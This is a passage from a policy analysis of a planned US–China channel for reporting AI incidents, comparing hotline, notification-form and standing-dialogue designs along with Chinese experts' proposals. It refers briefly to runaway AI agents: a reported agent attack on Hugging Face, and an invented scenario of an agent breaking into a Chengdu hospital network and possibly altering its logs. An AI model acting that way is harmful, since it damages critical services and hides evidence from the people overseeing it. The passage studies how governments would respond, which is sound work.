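The lack of designated offices doesn't seem to have delayed the promise much, because the two governments made it in September without naming any. But it helps explain why the mechanism wasn't running afterwards. In mid-November, people familiar with the discussions said that it was not yet operational and that the two sides had relied largely on direct contacts between senior officials, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. An American duty officer who needed to report a runaway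 AI agent would presumably have had to find someone who could reach Bessent.

### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for reviving the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm over Mythos in both capitals prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's trip in May. After meeting the leaders of America's top banks to discuss their vulnerabilities, Bessent was worried enough to advise internally that the government review future models before release. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

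The timing fits reasonably well with the claim that Mythos led to the dialogue. Mythos came about five weeks before the Beijing summit, which produced a dialogue, while the October 2025 summit did not. But two summits are a small sample, and governments preparing a state visit like to have something to announce that requires little of them.

The case is weaker for Beijing. Chinese officials had given misuse and loss of control more space in the 2025 edition of their safety framework, months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. Some people who dealt with the Chinese bureaucracy told Sheehan that officials were playing the model down as one more cyber problem, while others said they seemed shaken and wanted to talk. He had the impression that the Americans were the ones pushing the topic.

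Reports also credit the summer's incidents involving AI agents, above all the attack on Hugging Face in July. Officials were already discussing a channel in May, so the idea can't have come from these incidents, but they may have made it more urgent. Chan said that China was watching the American incidents very closely, and that Xi had named loss of control as a risk in a speech in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

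But on 17 September, two months after the attack, the same article described slow progress and a stalemate. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the two sides were supposed to hold a dialogue meeting before the summit, but that this now looked "entirely unlikely". Bessent and He met three days later. By then Xi's visit was only days away, which explains the date at least as well as the incidents do.

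The American change of mind was also incomplete. In the week before the New York meeting, Trump called the growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax", and his team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. Kat Duffy, an expert on digital policy, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026) that she was a little surprised to hear Trump and Kratsios repeat their hard line on AI at the United Nations after Bessent had been more open and diplomatic. The change seems to have gone furthest at the Treasury, which may partly explain why the AI incident channel came out of trade consultations.

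### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September result may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. In remarks reported by VOA, he said the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thought a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

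McGuire calls this result the limit even though he had wanted more. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as hoping for safety agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He is also critical of the current détente, which he described to NOTUS as "disastrous" on export controls.

His reasoning is strongest for agreements that would slow either country down, because a government that thinks it can win or catch up will be reluctant to hold back its own developers. It applies less well to the gaps in the September texts, since neither country would fall behind by naming an office or defining an incident. Reporting a particular incident could put a country at a disadvantage, however, because the report may expose a weakness. It is also risky to infer a limit from what the two governments have managed so far, since anyone doing so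 in 2025 would have concluded that AI talks were impossible.

### The chip controls of 16 November

In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander argued that export controls should stay out of the AI risk talks. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, agreed and argued that even an escalation need not prevent cooperation on AI safety. The US Commerce Department tested that claim three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

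Its new rule requires American suppliers to get permission before they sell advanced chips to data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's Ukrainian service puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 advanced Nvidia chips and reports that the department drafted the rule on instructions from the Treasury and the National Security Council. If so, Bessent's Treasury was preparing safety talks with China in the same weeks that it was ordering new restrictions on the country.

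China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day and said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders, as The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Neither government's September readout mentions chips, so outsiders can't easily tell which understanding the ministry meant. The ministry did not threaten to call off the AI talks in the statement as reported, and Trump and Xi met as planned.

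The separation held to that extent. But Xi was hosting the APEC summit and had many other reasons to receive Trump, so his hospitality is weak evidence about AI talks in particular. The negotiating teams' session planned for late November would be a better test, because chips could take over the agenda there as they did at Geneva. There is no public account of that session, so it is not known whether they did.

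Even if negotiators never mention chips, export controls could affect what each side is willing to report. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia and the model breaks into a foreign network. A candid warning from Beijing might reveal where the company got its computing power, and the Commerce Department could use that information to write the next restriction. Chinese officials would therefore have a reason to omit that detail or not call at all.

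### What the agreement removed and what it postponed

The September agreement ended the Trump administration's unwillingness to hold AI talks, which had caused the longest delay. It also gave the talks a senior official on each side and showed that Beijing would promise a channel while most of the chip controls stayed in place. The first two gains depend heavily on the people now in office. When the Trump administration took over, it did not follow Sullivan's advice to keep the dialogue going.

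The two governments put off resolving their disagreement about which AI dangers matter most, and they put off choosing who would run the line. They also did not agree in writing to protect the safety talks from disputes over chips.

They also made the talks more dependent on trade in one respect, by holding them under the trade consultation mechanism. The Straits Times reported that, as of mid-November, the truce that had lowered the two countries' tariffs was due to expire in January 2027. If it lapses and the trade negotiators stop meeting, the officials who are supposed to finish the AI incident channel will lose their regular opportunity to work on it.

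## The main designs for an AI crisis channel

The negotiators who must finish the AI incident channel can start from designs researchers have published. Ruhl proposed an emergency hotline in June 2024. Elmgren and Koh outlined a notification channel after the Beijing summit of May 2026, and Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing dialogue that September. Other writers disagree about how much the two governments should try to settle in advance, which matters for all three designs.

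The designs are easier to compare with one event in mind. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu at three in the morning, and the hospital's systems go down. (This is Kyle Chan's example again, with a place and time added.) The company notices and tells an official in Washington, where it is mid-afternoon.

### An emergency hotline

Ruhl published his article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, on 3 June 2024, about three weeks after the Geneva meeting. He wants a line that leaders can use to manage both civilian and military AI incidents quickly. The two governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing links. He doesn't name the offices involved, but the official in Washington would presumably take the hospital case to the White House, and someone with the president's authority would call Beijing.

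The design is modelled on two Cold War agreements between Washington and Moscow. The first, in 1963, set up a direct communications link, and the second, a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, set out some occasions for using it. Each government promised to tell the other immediately if an accident or an unauthorised act might set off one of its nuclear weapons and create a risk of war. They also promised to give warning of certain missile launches, and to do everything possible to disarm or destroy a weapon involved in such an incident.

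Ruhl proposes that the United States and China sign an equivalent, an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement". Besides covering accidents, it could require each government to announce major AI training runs and the deployment of new military systems that use AI. He notes that a 2023 executive order already required American companies to report major training runs to the US government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the government lost one source of the information it would have to share.

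The comparison with missiles works better for the military systems than for the training runs. Governments announce a missile test because the other side's radar will see it anyway and might take it for an attack. China can't see an American training run on radar, and nobody would mistake one for an attack. From a notice, Beijing would mainly learn that a more capable American model may exist in a few months, which is valuable to a competitor and hard for Beijing to check. A new type of uncrewed ship on patrol is much closer to a missile test, because the other navy will meet it.

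On the hotline, the caller could say anything that seems useful, and Beijing could ask questions straight away. Ruhl proposes no set message format, duty to reply or regular meetings. This freedom suits an event that nobody foresaw, but it also means that two people who may never have spoken before have to work out through interpreters, in the middle of the night for one of them, what an "agent" is and whether it is still inside the hospital.

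Ruhl thinks the idea is politically realistic. He notes that the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised the US government, suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement about incidents at sea. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, developed the idea in a study, and Ruhl discloses that the fund he manages paid for it. He also cites Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's PLA, who has pointed to the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the two countries' rivalry. But this support is for rules about military encounters, so it gives little indication of whether either government would call the other over a company's software.

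Ruhl's main doubt is whether anyone would answer. He admits that both governments would have to use a hotline after agreeing to it, and that Beijing has ignored crisis lines before, including after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. He therefore calls for more work on a shared culture of using hotlines. His hope is fair, but a line used only in emergencies gives people few chances to develop that culture. The advance notices, whatever their other problems, would at least produce some routine communication.

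### A notification channel

As one option among several, Elmgren and Koh suggest a channel run by civil servants. The State Department would run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier developers. China's Foreign Ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration. The choice is still open in practice, because Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for this kind of diplomacy with China, and that Beijing has a similar problem.

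The official in Washington would now fill in a form. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the two governments develop a standard template with shared categories, drawing on existing work such as the reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. The official might report when the agent entered the hospital network, which systems it reached, whether it is still active and how to block it. Translators could prepare the standard phrases in advance. A form also makes it easier for officials to admit what they don't know, because writing "cause unknown" in a box looks much less evasive than hesitating on the telephone.

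Sending the notice would be voluntary. Elmgren and Koh chose the word "notification" because "reporting" suggests an obligation to a regulator. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, which distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is continuous and depends on a relationship, while incident reporting starts with a particular event that meets set criteria and usually goes one way, from the party that knows about the event to an authority. Elmgren and Koh use these distinctions in a three-tier framework for when a government would use the channel and how it would work in each case.

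Under a voluntary scheme, a government that receives a notice doesn't have to reply. That keeps the obligations of joining light, but an official in Washington who sends a notice doesn't know whether anyone in Beijing has read it. The two governments could fix this with little effort by requiring a receipt. Beijing could send "received at 03:20, passed to technical staff" without committing itself to anything, and Washington would then know that it needn't try the embassy as well.

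Elmgren and Koh also want staff at both ends to exchange routine messages between emergencies, to keep the channel "operationally warm". The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center is a precedent. It was set up in the 1980s to exchange notices with Moscow about things like missile launches. Most of these notices are routine, but by handling them the staff learn the forms and soon notice if a link has failed.

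The channel would have only two members and cover a narrow subject, and both governments would formally recognise it and agree on how to renew it. A renewal date is useful because each government has to review the channel every few years and decide whether to keep funding it. But a government could also use the date to bargain, for example by threatening to let the channel lapse if renewal comes up during a dispute over Taiwan.

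Elmgren and Koh expect Americans to worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Their safeguard is what they call roughly symmetric risk perception. If both governments believe they need the channel equally, neither can demand concessions for it. They see signs of this in the American reaction to Claude Mythos and in China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan, which places AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

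The logic is sound, but the Chinese evidence is incomplete. By listing AI among its domestic emergencies, China's government has shown that it fears AI accidents at home, but not that it wants to tell Americans about them or would value American warnings enough to keep the channel open when relations are bad. If Beijing kept the channel open during a dispute in which it cancelled other talks, that would be evidence that it values the warnings that much.

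Elmgren and Koh call their recommendations provisional. When they wrote, the scope and participants of the new US–China dialogue were unclear, so they could not say which offices would make the best hosts. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts, but they concede that no channel between the two countries is immune.

### A standing dialogue

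Neither a hotline nor a form helps much if the two governments disagree about what counts as an incident. Godek and Elmgren propose a US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID) with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
- routine exchange of information about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
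- consultation and review after an incident.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, much as in the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue under President Obama. Subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would do the detailed work on military and non-military matters. The two governments would introduce these arrangements in phases. Problems with AI in physical military equipment, such as drones, would go to existing defence channels.

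In the Chengdu hospital example, AIRID would operate before and after the night of the crisis. If its subgroups had finished the notification procedures, the official in Washington would follow them, and the result would closely resemble the channel Elmgren and Koh describe. If they hadn't, he would have a list of people he had met but no agreed way to reach them at three in the morning. The two proposals, both of which Elmgren worked on, are better understood as parts of one plan than as rivals.

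The review afterwards is the most original part. Suppose Washington told Beijing during the crisis that the break-in was an accident. A month later, American and Chinese specialists could go through what the company had found, and the Chinese side could judge whether the story held up. A government that expects such a review has more reason to tell the truth, because a lie could be exposed while it still needs the other side's trust. The review only works if the company's records are good and Washington is willing to show some of them to Chinese officials, which is unlikely to be easy. Even a partial review, though, would give Beijing some evidence for judging what Washington said in the next call.

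### The maritime precedent

Godek and Elmgren base their structure on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministries signed in January 1998. The two countries' forces had been operating closer together, which had nearly led to serious incidents several times. In October 1994, a Chinese submarine and Chinese fighter jets came dangerously close to US Seventh Fleet ships, including the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, in the Yellow Sea. Chinese officials complained that American reconnaissance aircraft were flying too close to their airspace. The United States then sent two aircraft carriers during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96.

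The agreement provides for annual meetings, working groups on particular subjects, and special meetings when both sides want to discuss a specific problem. Officers talk about topics such as search and rescue, how ships should communicate when they meet, and how to interpret the international rules for avoiding collisions. The agreement did not create an emergency line, address who owns which waters, or settle whether American aircraft may gather intelligence off the Chinese coast.

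The narrow scope made the meetings possible but left the main source of danger in place. On 1 April 2001, an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days while diplomats negotiated their release. Officers discussed the collision under the maritime agreement at a special meeting in Guam that September, more than five months later.

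Politics has repeatedly interrupted the meetings. In December 2020, Chinese officers did not attend a scheduled video session after the two sides argued over the agenda. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled the talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Officers did not meet under the agreement again until April 2024.

This record supports part of what Godek and Elmgren claim for the agreement. It has lasted more than a quarter of a century, through several crises and at least one long break, and both militaries have found it worth returning to. Officers have also used the meetings to review how crews follow the rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air that the two ministries adopted in 2014. It is harder to say whether any of this prevented a collision, because avoided accidents aren't recorded.

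But the breaks came when relations were bad, which is when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. A dialogue like this can help people prepare for a crisis and learn from it, but given the maritime record, it would be unwise to count on the dialogue during one. That is a strong argument for a separate channel that works even when the meetings have stopped.

AI also differs from shipping in who witnesses an incident, which makes the precedent less reassuring. When two warships pass too close, both navies see it, and each can question its own captain. In the Chengdu case, the best witnesses work for a private company. Godek and Elmgren partly address this problem by bringing industry representatives into the subgroups.

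Annual meetings also risk long gaps, since cancelling one leaves two years between conversations. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* would have the two sides meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, with working groups operating in between. If one meeting were cancelled, the next would still come within six months of the last. Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, drafted the plan with OpenAI's model Astra, arguing that AI should have a say in talks about AI. He would keep Bessent and He Lifeng in charge.

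Bishop's agenda is far wider than that of the maritime agreement. It ranges from nuclear command systems and incident notification to financial stability, job losses and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). If Godek and Elmgren are right that narrow talks last longer, this breadth is a drawback, because a quarrel over one subject could hold up the rest. But a broad agenda gives senior people a reason to keep coming, and incidents alone may be too rare to fill four meetings a year. Bishop himself doubts that the politics will allow his plan.

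### Getting into the habit

Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology argue that the United States and China need to talk regularly before the first AI crisis. Regular talks would matter most for the judgement calls that no protocol can settle.

The duty officer in Beijing who receives the notice about the hospital has to decide whether to wake a superior. If he has already received forty American notices, all of them accurate and most of them routine, he has some reason to believe this one, and he may also notice that it is different. Without that history, he can judge the notice only by the state of relations between the two countries, which on most days would make him suspicious.

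Private experts have some of this practice already. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe in *Ahead of Beijing* how they made the American case about loss of control and listened to their counterparts on a trip to China about two weeks before the May summit. But that familiarity belongs to three researchers who would not be on duty when a notice came in. Officials have to build their own, and the talks so far have mostly involved people too senior to staff the channel overnight.

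### Should the two governments agree on red lines?

MacCarthy and Schonander quote Paul Triolo's proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" in which the United States and China would define red lines in advance on five matters: cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and the use of AI by third parties such as terrorists.

A red line is conduct that a government will not tolerate, while a trigger is an event that warrants a call. Agreed red lines could calm a crisis. If the United States and China had both declared AI attacks on hospitals off limits, and an American AI agent then attacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials would know that Washington had already publicly condemned such attacks. American officials could point to the declaration and promise to stop the agent.

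A red line would also turn a malfunction report into an admission. The official in Washington would have to report that an American system had done something his government promised would not happen, and lawyers will want to read that notice before it goes out. The longer they take, the longer the hospital's staff go without knowing how to block the agent. Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing that an accident doesn't cross the line if the government reports it promptly. That would reward fast calls, but it would again raise the question of how to tell an accident from an attack.

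Of Triolo's five red lines, the one against model theft would be the hardest to agree on, because the US government says Chinese companies have already crossed it. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training their own models on the output, and said the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing rejected the accusation as groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

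Triolo does not expect the talks to produce arms control. He told VOA that a channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that how long it lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. For example, a notice about the hospital might describe a software flaw that the agent exploited. If Chinese hackers used the same flaw against an American target the following week, the United States probably wouldn't send another notice.

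### The argument against arms control

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, think Triolo's mechanism is more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase of talks. They object even more to the mutual constraints that Chris McGuire hopes for. In May, a week before Trump went to Beijing, they had already advised the two governments not to negotiate specific outcomes, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026).

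MacCarthy and Schonander prefer what Matt Sheehan calls parallel action, in which each government adopts a precaution because it wants that precaution, and tells the other how it went. Neither has to verify anything, because neither relies on the other's promise. In arms control negotiations, each side gives something up because the other does. MacCarthy and Schonander reason that if the two governments treated AI safety this way, a country might hold back a sensible test of its own models until it got something in return.

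They offer the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as an example. In their account, each president already wanted humans to control the decision to launch, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce that position. They propose that specialists meet often to compare methods for testing models and keeping them within safe environments. They don't think the two governments should aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Red lines might come up after a long period of building confidence.

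This is a persuasive account of how to talk about testing, but a less complete account of a crisis channel. Two governments can test their models in parallel, but to run a crisis channel they have to agree on the address, the language and the hours, and each relies on the other to be there. MacCarthy and Schonander partly admit this when they suggest that the exchange might include a commitment to get in touch between scheduled meetings if something extraordinary or urgent happens. That commitment would be a small crisis channel, and it would need at least a rough common idea of what "urgent" means.

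Most of the dispute fades once agreement on procedures is separated from agreement on limits. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the free-market think tank R Street fears that talks will drift towards enforceable limits on American companies. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of battle fleets, and the 1972 ban on biological weapons, both of which began as conversations. Yet it supports setting up crisis management channels with China, because they would not constrain American AI development.

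The disagreement over red lines is about timing. Triolo's red lines would be most useful in a crisis, when each side needs to know what the other regards as intolerable. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right that the trust needed to draw them doesn't exist yet, but if the governments wait for that trust, they will have no agreed red lines when the first serious incident happens.

### Which design the September wording resembles

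| | Emergency hotline | Notification channel | Standing dialogue (AIRID) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sends and receives | Leaders or senior officials; no offices named | Civilian agencies, with diplomats and technical staff at each end | A coordinating group and subgroups, including people from industry |
| What they exchange | Explanations and questions; perhaps notice of training runs and military deployments | Technical facts about an incident, on a standard form | Definitions, routine information, notification procedures and reviews of past incidents |
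| Reply owed | No stated duty, though a live call allows one | None; the channel is voluntary | Discussion at the meetings |
| How often the parties meet | No regular meetings | Routine exchanges between emergencies | Regularly |
| What the proposers admit | Governments may not use it, and Beijing has ignored such lines before | The best hosts are unclear, domestic reporting is weak, and politics could disrupt it | It lasts only if the scope stays narrow and both sides see value in it |

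The September texts most resemble a notification channel alongside a standing dialogue, which Elmgren and Koh had suggested if the dialogue became permanent. The American proposal in New York for a notification system supports this reading. The two governments also kept the AI channel separate from the memorandum on military crisis communication, which is consistent with wanting civilians to run it.

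The promised dialogue covers much less than AIRID. The governments agreed to "exchange views" but did not mention shared definitions or reviews after an incident, and they set no red lines.

The planned link does not exactly match the notification channel either. The governments' wording leaves room for a hotline, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), which advertised a discussion for 23 November, called the link an "emergency incident communication channel". Neither government's text contains the word "emergency" or the limits that Elmgren and Koh thought important, such as keeping to technical facts and leaving out the question of blame. The official with news of the Chengdu hospital would therefore not know whether he should tell Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered what happened there.

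## What Track II dialogues and Chinese experts have proposed

American researchers wrote most of the designs above, but Chinese experts have published proposals too. Several have spent years discussing AI accidents with Americans in Track II dialogues, where participants don't speak for their governments. Their writing gives some idea of what Beijing might accept.

### Inside one dialogue

The best-documented of these dialogues grew out of a conference that Tsinghua CISS hosted in July 2019, where people from Brookings suggested regular talks to Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. The first meeting took place that October. Fu and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the talks, according to the South China Morning Post. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, later headed the American team. The two teams had met 14 times by June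 2026, Tsinghua CISS reports in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of five essays.

Participants described their methods at a public Brookings event, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak frankly. The two sides exchanged memos before the early meetings, and Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. Americans who believe that Chinese engineers don't understand these failures and will rush unsafe weapons into service have an excuse to cut corners as well, and the memos removed that excuse, at least for the people who read them.

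The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of them and wrote scenarios in which nobody could tell who had caused an accident. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. This seems a good way to practise for a crisis line, because players have a reason to want rules that are fair to both sides when they don't know whether they will have to explain the accident or believe the explanation.

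Another product was a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. For the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems", the teams compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published. They did not try to agree on definitions. A glossary like this could help a duty officer in Beijing understand a term in an American message, even while the two governments disagree about how to define it.

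### How an idea might reach a ministry

David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, says officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says outside experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". A ministry can use the ideas it likes and ignore the rest. This deniability also makes their influence hard to trace, because a government that uses an idea doesn't have to say where it came from.

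Ideas from these dialogues could plausibly reach governments in several ways. Former American officials such as Kahl know people still in government and may return to it themselves. In China, Tsinghua CISS does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. The finance ministry could matter because one of its vice ministers joined the discussions about an AI incident channel. Officials can also sit in on meetings. *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), Tsinghua CISS's report on a similar dialogue it runs with European experts, recommends inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers.

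The strongest documented case concerns nuclear weapons. Shortly before the official Geneva talks in May 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the two teams already agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl later presented the Lima statement, made six months after Geneva, as the presidents' endorsement of a point the dialogue's participants had agreed on.

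This shows that the experts had the idea before the presidents did, but not that the presidents got it from them. If each president already wanted humans in control, as MacCarthy and Schonander believe, diplomats could have written the sentence without the experts' help. The dialogue may still have reassured American officials that Beijing would accept the wording. None of these accounts names an official who brought it into the negotiations.

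MacCarthy and Schonander also credit the dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for Geneva. But Ryan Hass of Brookings, another participant, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and says that the delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Years of unofficial talks evidently had not prevented that. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, claims more broadly that Track II statements have "informed" later official negotiations. This is believable, but "informed" could mean only that a negotiator read them.

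The evidence is weaker still for the crisis channel. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, called for "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", and in September the two governments promised a "communication channel" for such incidents. The wording is similar, but Ruhl had proposed an American version two years earlier, and the American side raised the idea of an alert system at the New York meeting. No public document traces the September promise to a Track II meeting.

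### What the dialogues said about emergencies

The dialogue's published work covers military AI in more detail than which officials should contact each other. The 2024 Brookings statement raises but does not answer the question of which channels the two governments should use to clarify their intentions when a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) originates in one country and spreads in the other.

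In February 2026 the teams met in Munich and discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Members of both delegations then wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Bessent chose the same subject for the official dialogue in May, but by then Claude Mythos was a separate reason to choose it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries, have dealt with emergencies more directly. In September 2024 the group met for three days in Venice. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, as well as Xue Lan, a governance expert at Tsinghua. In Beijing, the group had already recommended red lines for AI development, and it now wanted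 ways to enforce them.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on states to prepare for emergencies. This recommendation is headed "Emergency Preparedness Agreements", according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Under these agreements, national AI safety authorities would meet and work together, as IT-Online explains. The IDAIS scientists thought that highly capable systems would probably arrive within decades but might arrive very soon, so states should not wait for a firmer forecast.

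Such agreements would be closer to a standing dialogue than to a hotline. If China and the United States each had an authority with a clear mandate, the agreements would give the official with news of the Chengdu hospital a counterpart who understands AI, but they would not by themselves ensure that the counterpart was available at all hours. IDAIS met again in Shanghai in July 2025. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, that meeting dealt mainly with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

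In the dialogue between CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation organisation, Chinese and European experts considered a more ordinary accident, in which a military AI system mistakes a civilian ship for something else. They worried that agencies and countries had no standard procedures for communicating after such a mistake, and they recommended exchanging information so that states could respond to incidents in time. The first failure may be inside one government, since a navy can't promptly tell a foreign capital about an accident that its own coastguard hasn't reported.

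### What Chinese experts want a line to do

In her *Foreign Policy* article of August 2026, Xiao suggests that both governments start by designating emergency contact points in their relevant agencies. These could grow into a formal crisis mechanism as the official dialogue matures. She would use such mechanisms for major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, serious cyber events involving AI, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and notices of vulnerabilities in AI systems.

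Xiao's proposal is modest because she doesn't think either government is ready for more. The people who best understand advanced AI work in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, while governments hold the power to act in a crisis. She calls this an "expertise-authority gap". A list of contacts does not close the gap, but it can be made quickly, before the two governments finish building their AI safety institutions.

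Xiao cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly, because an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent. This is a less convincing argument for a crisis line, because the defenders could download the open model without calling anyone in China.

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, gives the most precise Chinese description of a hotline. In his essay on military AI in the CISS collection, he says officials should use the line to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, whether it is confined to one place, whether it is only a malfunction, whether someone has disguised what is happening, and whether it is still spreading. They would not use it to try to resolve the crisis, or to decide who was responsible while events were still unfolding.

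Qi also proposes a minimum message that the two governments could exchange quickly. Applied to the Chengdu hospital, it might read:

- **Time window:** from 02:40, still continuing
- **Sector affected:** hospitals
- **Initial confidence about the source:** high that the agent is American, moderate that nobody ordered the attack
- **Signs of disguise:** the agent may have altered its logs
- **Steps taken to stop the spread:** the company has cut off the agent's access to its servers

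The headings are Qi's and the entries are invented. The message resembles the standard form that Elmgren and Koh recommend, but they would leave out attribution, while Qi asks for a first estimate. Qi's version is better suited to a disclaimer, because an American official could say what he believed and how sure he was without asking the Chinese side to accept it as a verdict. The estimate is risky, though, because a government that says "moderate" and turns out to be wrong may look as if it was hiding something.

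Dong Ting, a researcher at CISS, addresses the deepfake problem that Brookings left unresolved. Someone can make a convincing fake video in minutes, but forensic experts may need days or weeks to examine it, and few leaders can tell an angry public to wait. She proposes adding a procedure to the two countries' existing crisis links. When AI-generated content threatened to cause a serious dispute, the governments would take a few hours to check with each other before reacting.

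A few hours is too short for the forensic work, so the pause would often end before anyone knew the truth. One government could still use the pause to tell the other that a speech never took place or that an order was never given. A procedure agreed in advance would also give a leader a reason to give for waiting when people demanded an immediate response. But a government that wanted a confrontation would not use the procedure.

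The essays by Qi and Dong are in Chinese, and CISS also published them in English. Their publication in Chinese is slight evidence that Chinese experts don't discuss crisis lines only to impress foreigners, but it doesn't show that the government agrees with them. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, warns that such views are not official policy, although they help shape the debate in China.

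### The conditions they attach

Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out terms for cooperation in the state-owned newspaper China Daily on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026) names three principles: reciprocity, boundaries and openness.

She uses reciprocity to mean that one side must not write the standards while the other submits to inspection. She writes that China will not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment or technology-review frameworks that Washington alone defines. She supports compatible formats for evaluating models, a shared vocabulary of risks, and exchanges about testing methods. She rejects treating one country's test results as an international standard, and she doesn't want safety evaluations to become a pretext for auditing model weights (the numbers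 a model learns in training), training data or core engineering details.

This condition would affect even a simple notification form. If American officials drafted the form from Western models and asked Beijing to sign it, they would be doing roughly what Cai objects to. A form that both sides drafted might have nearly the same fields and be much easier for Beijing to accept.

Her limit on audits is more awkward, because a disclaimer needs evidence to be convincing. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's network. Officials in Washington would want to know why, and part of the answer might be in the model itself. Cai's terms would probably allow American investigators to see extracts from logs but not to examine the model. American companies would be unlikely to open their models to Chinese investigators either.

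On boundaries, Cai accepts talks about cyberattacks, loss of control, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command, and she explicitly includes incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. But she does not want security to become a general excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. On openness, she wants developing countries and international bodies to have a role in making the rules. Including them need not delay a bilateral hotline.

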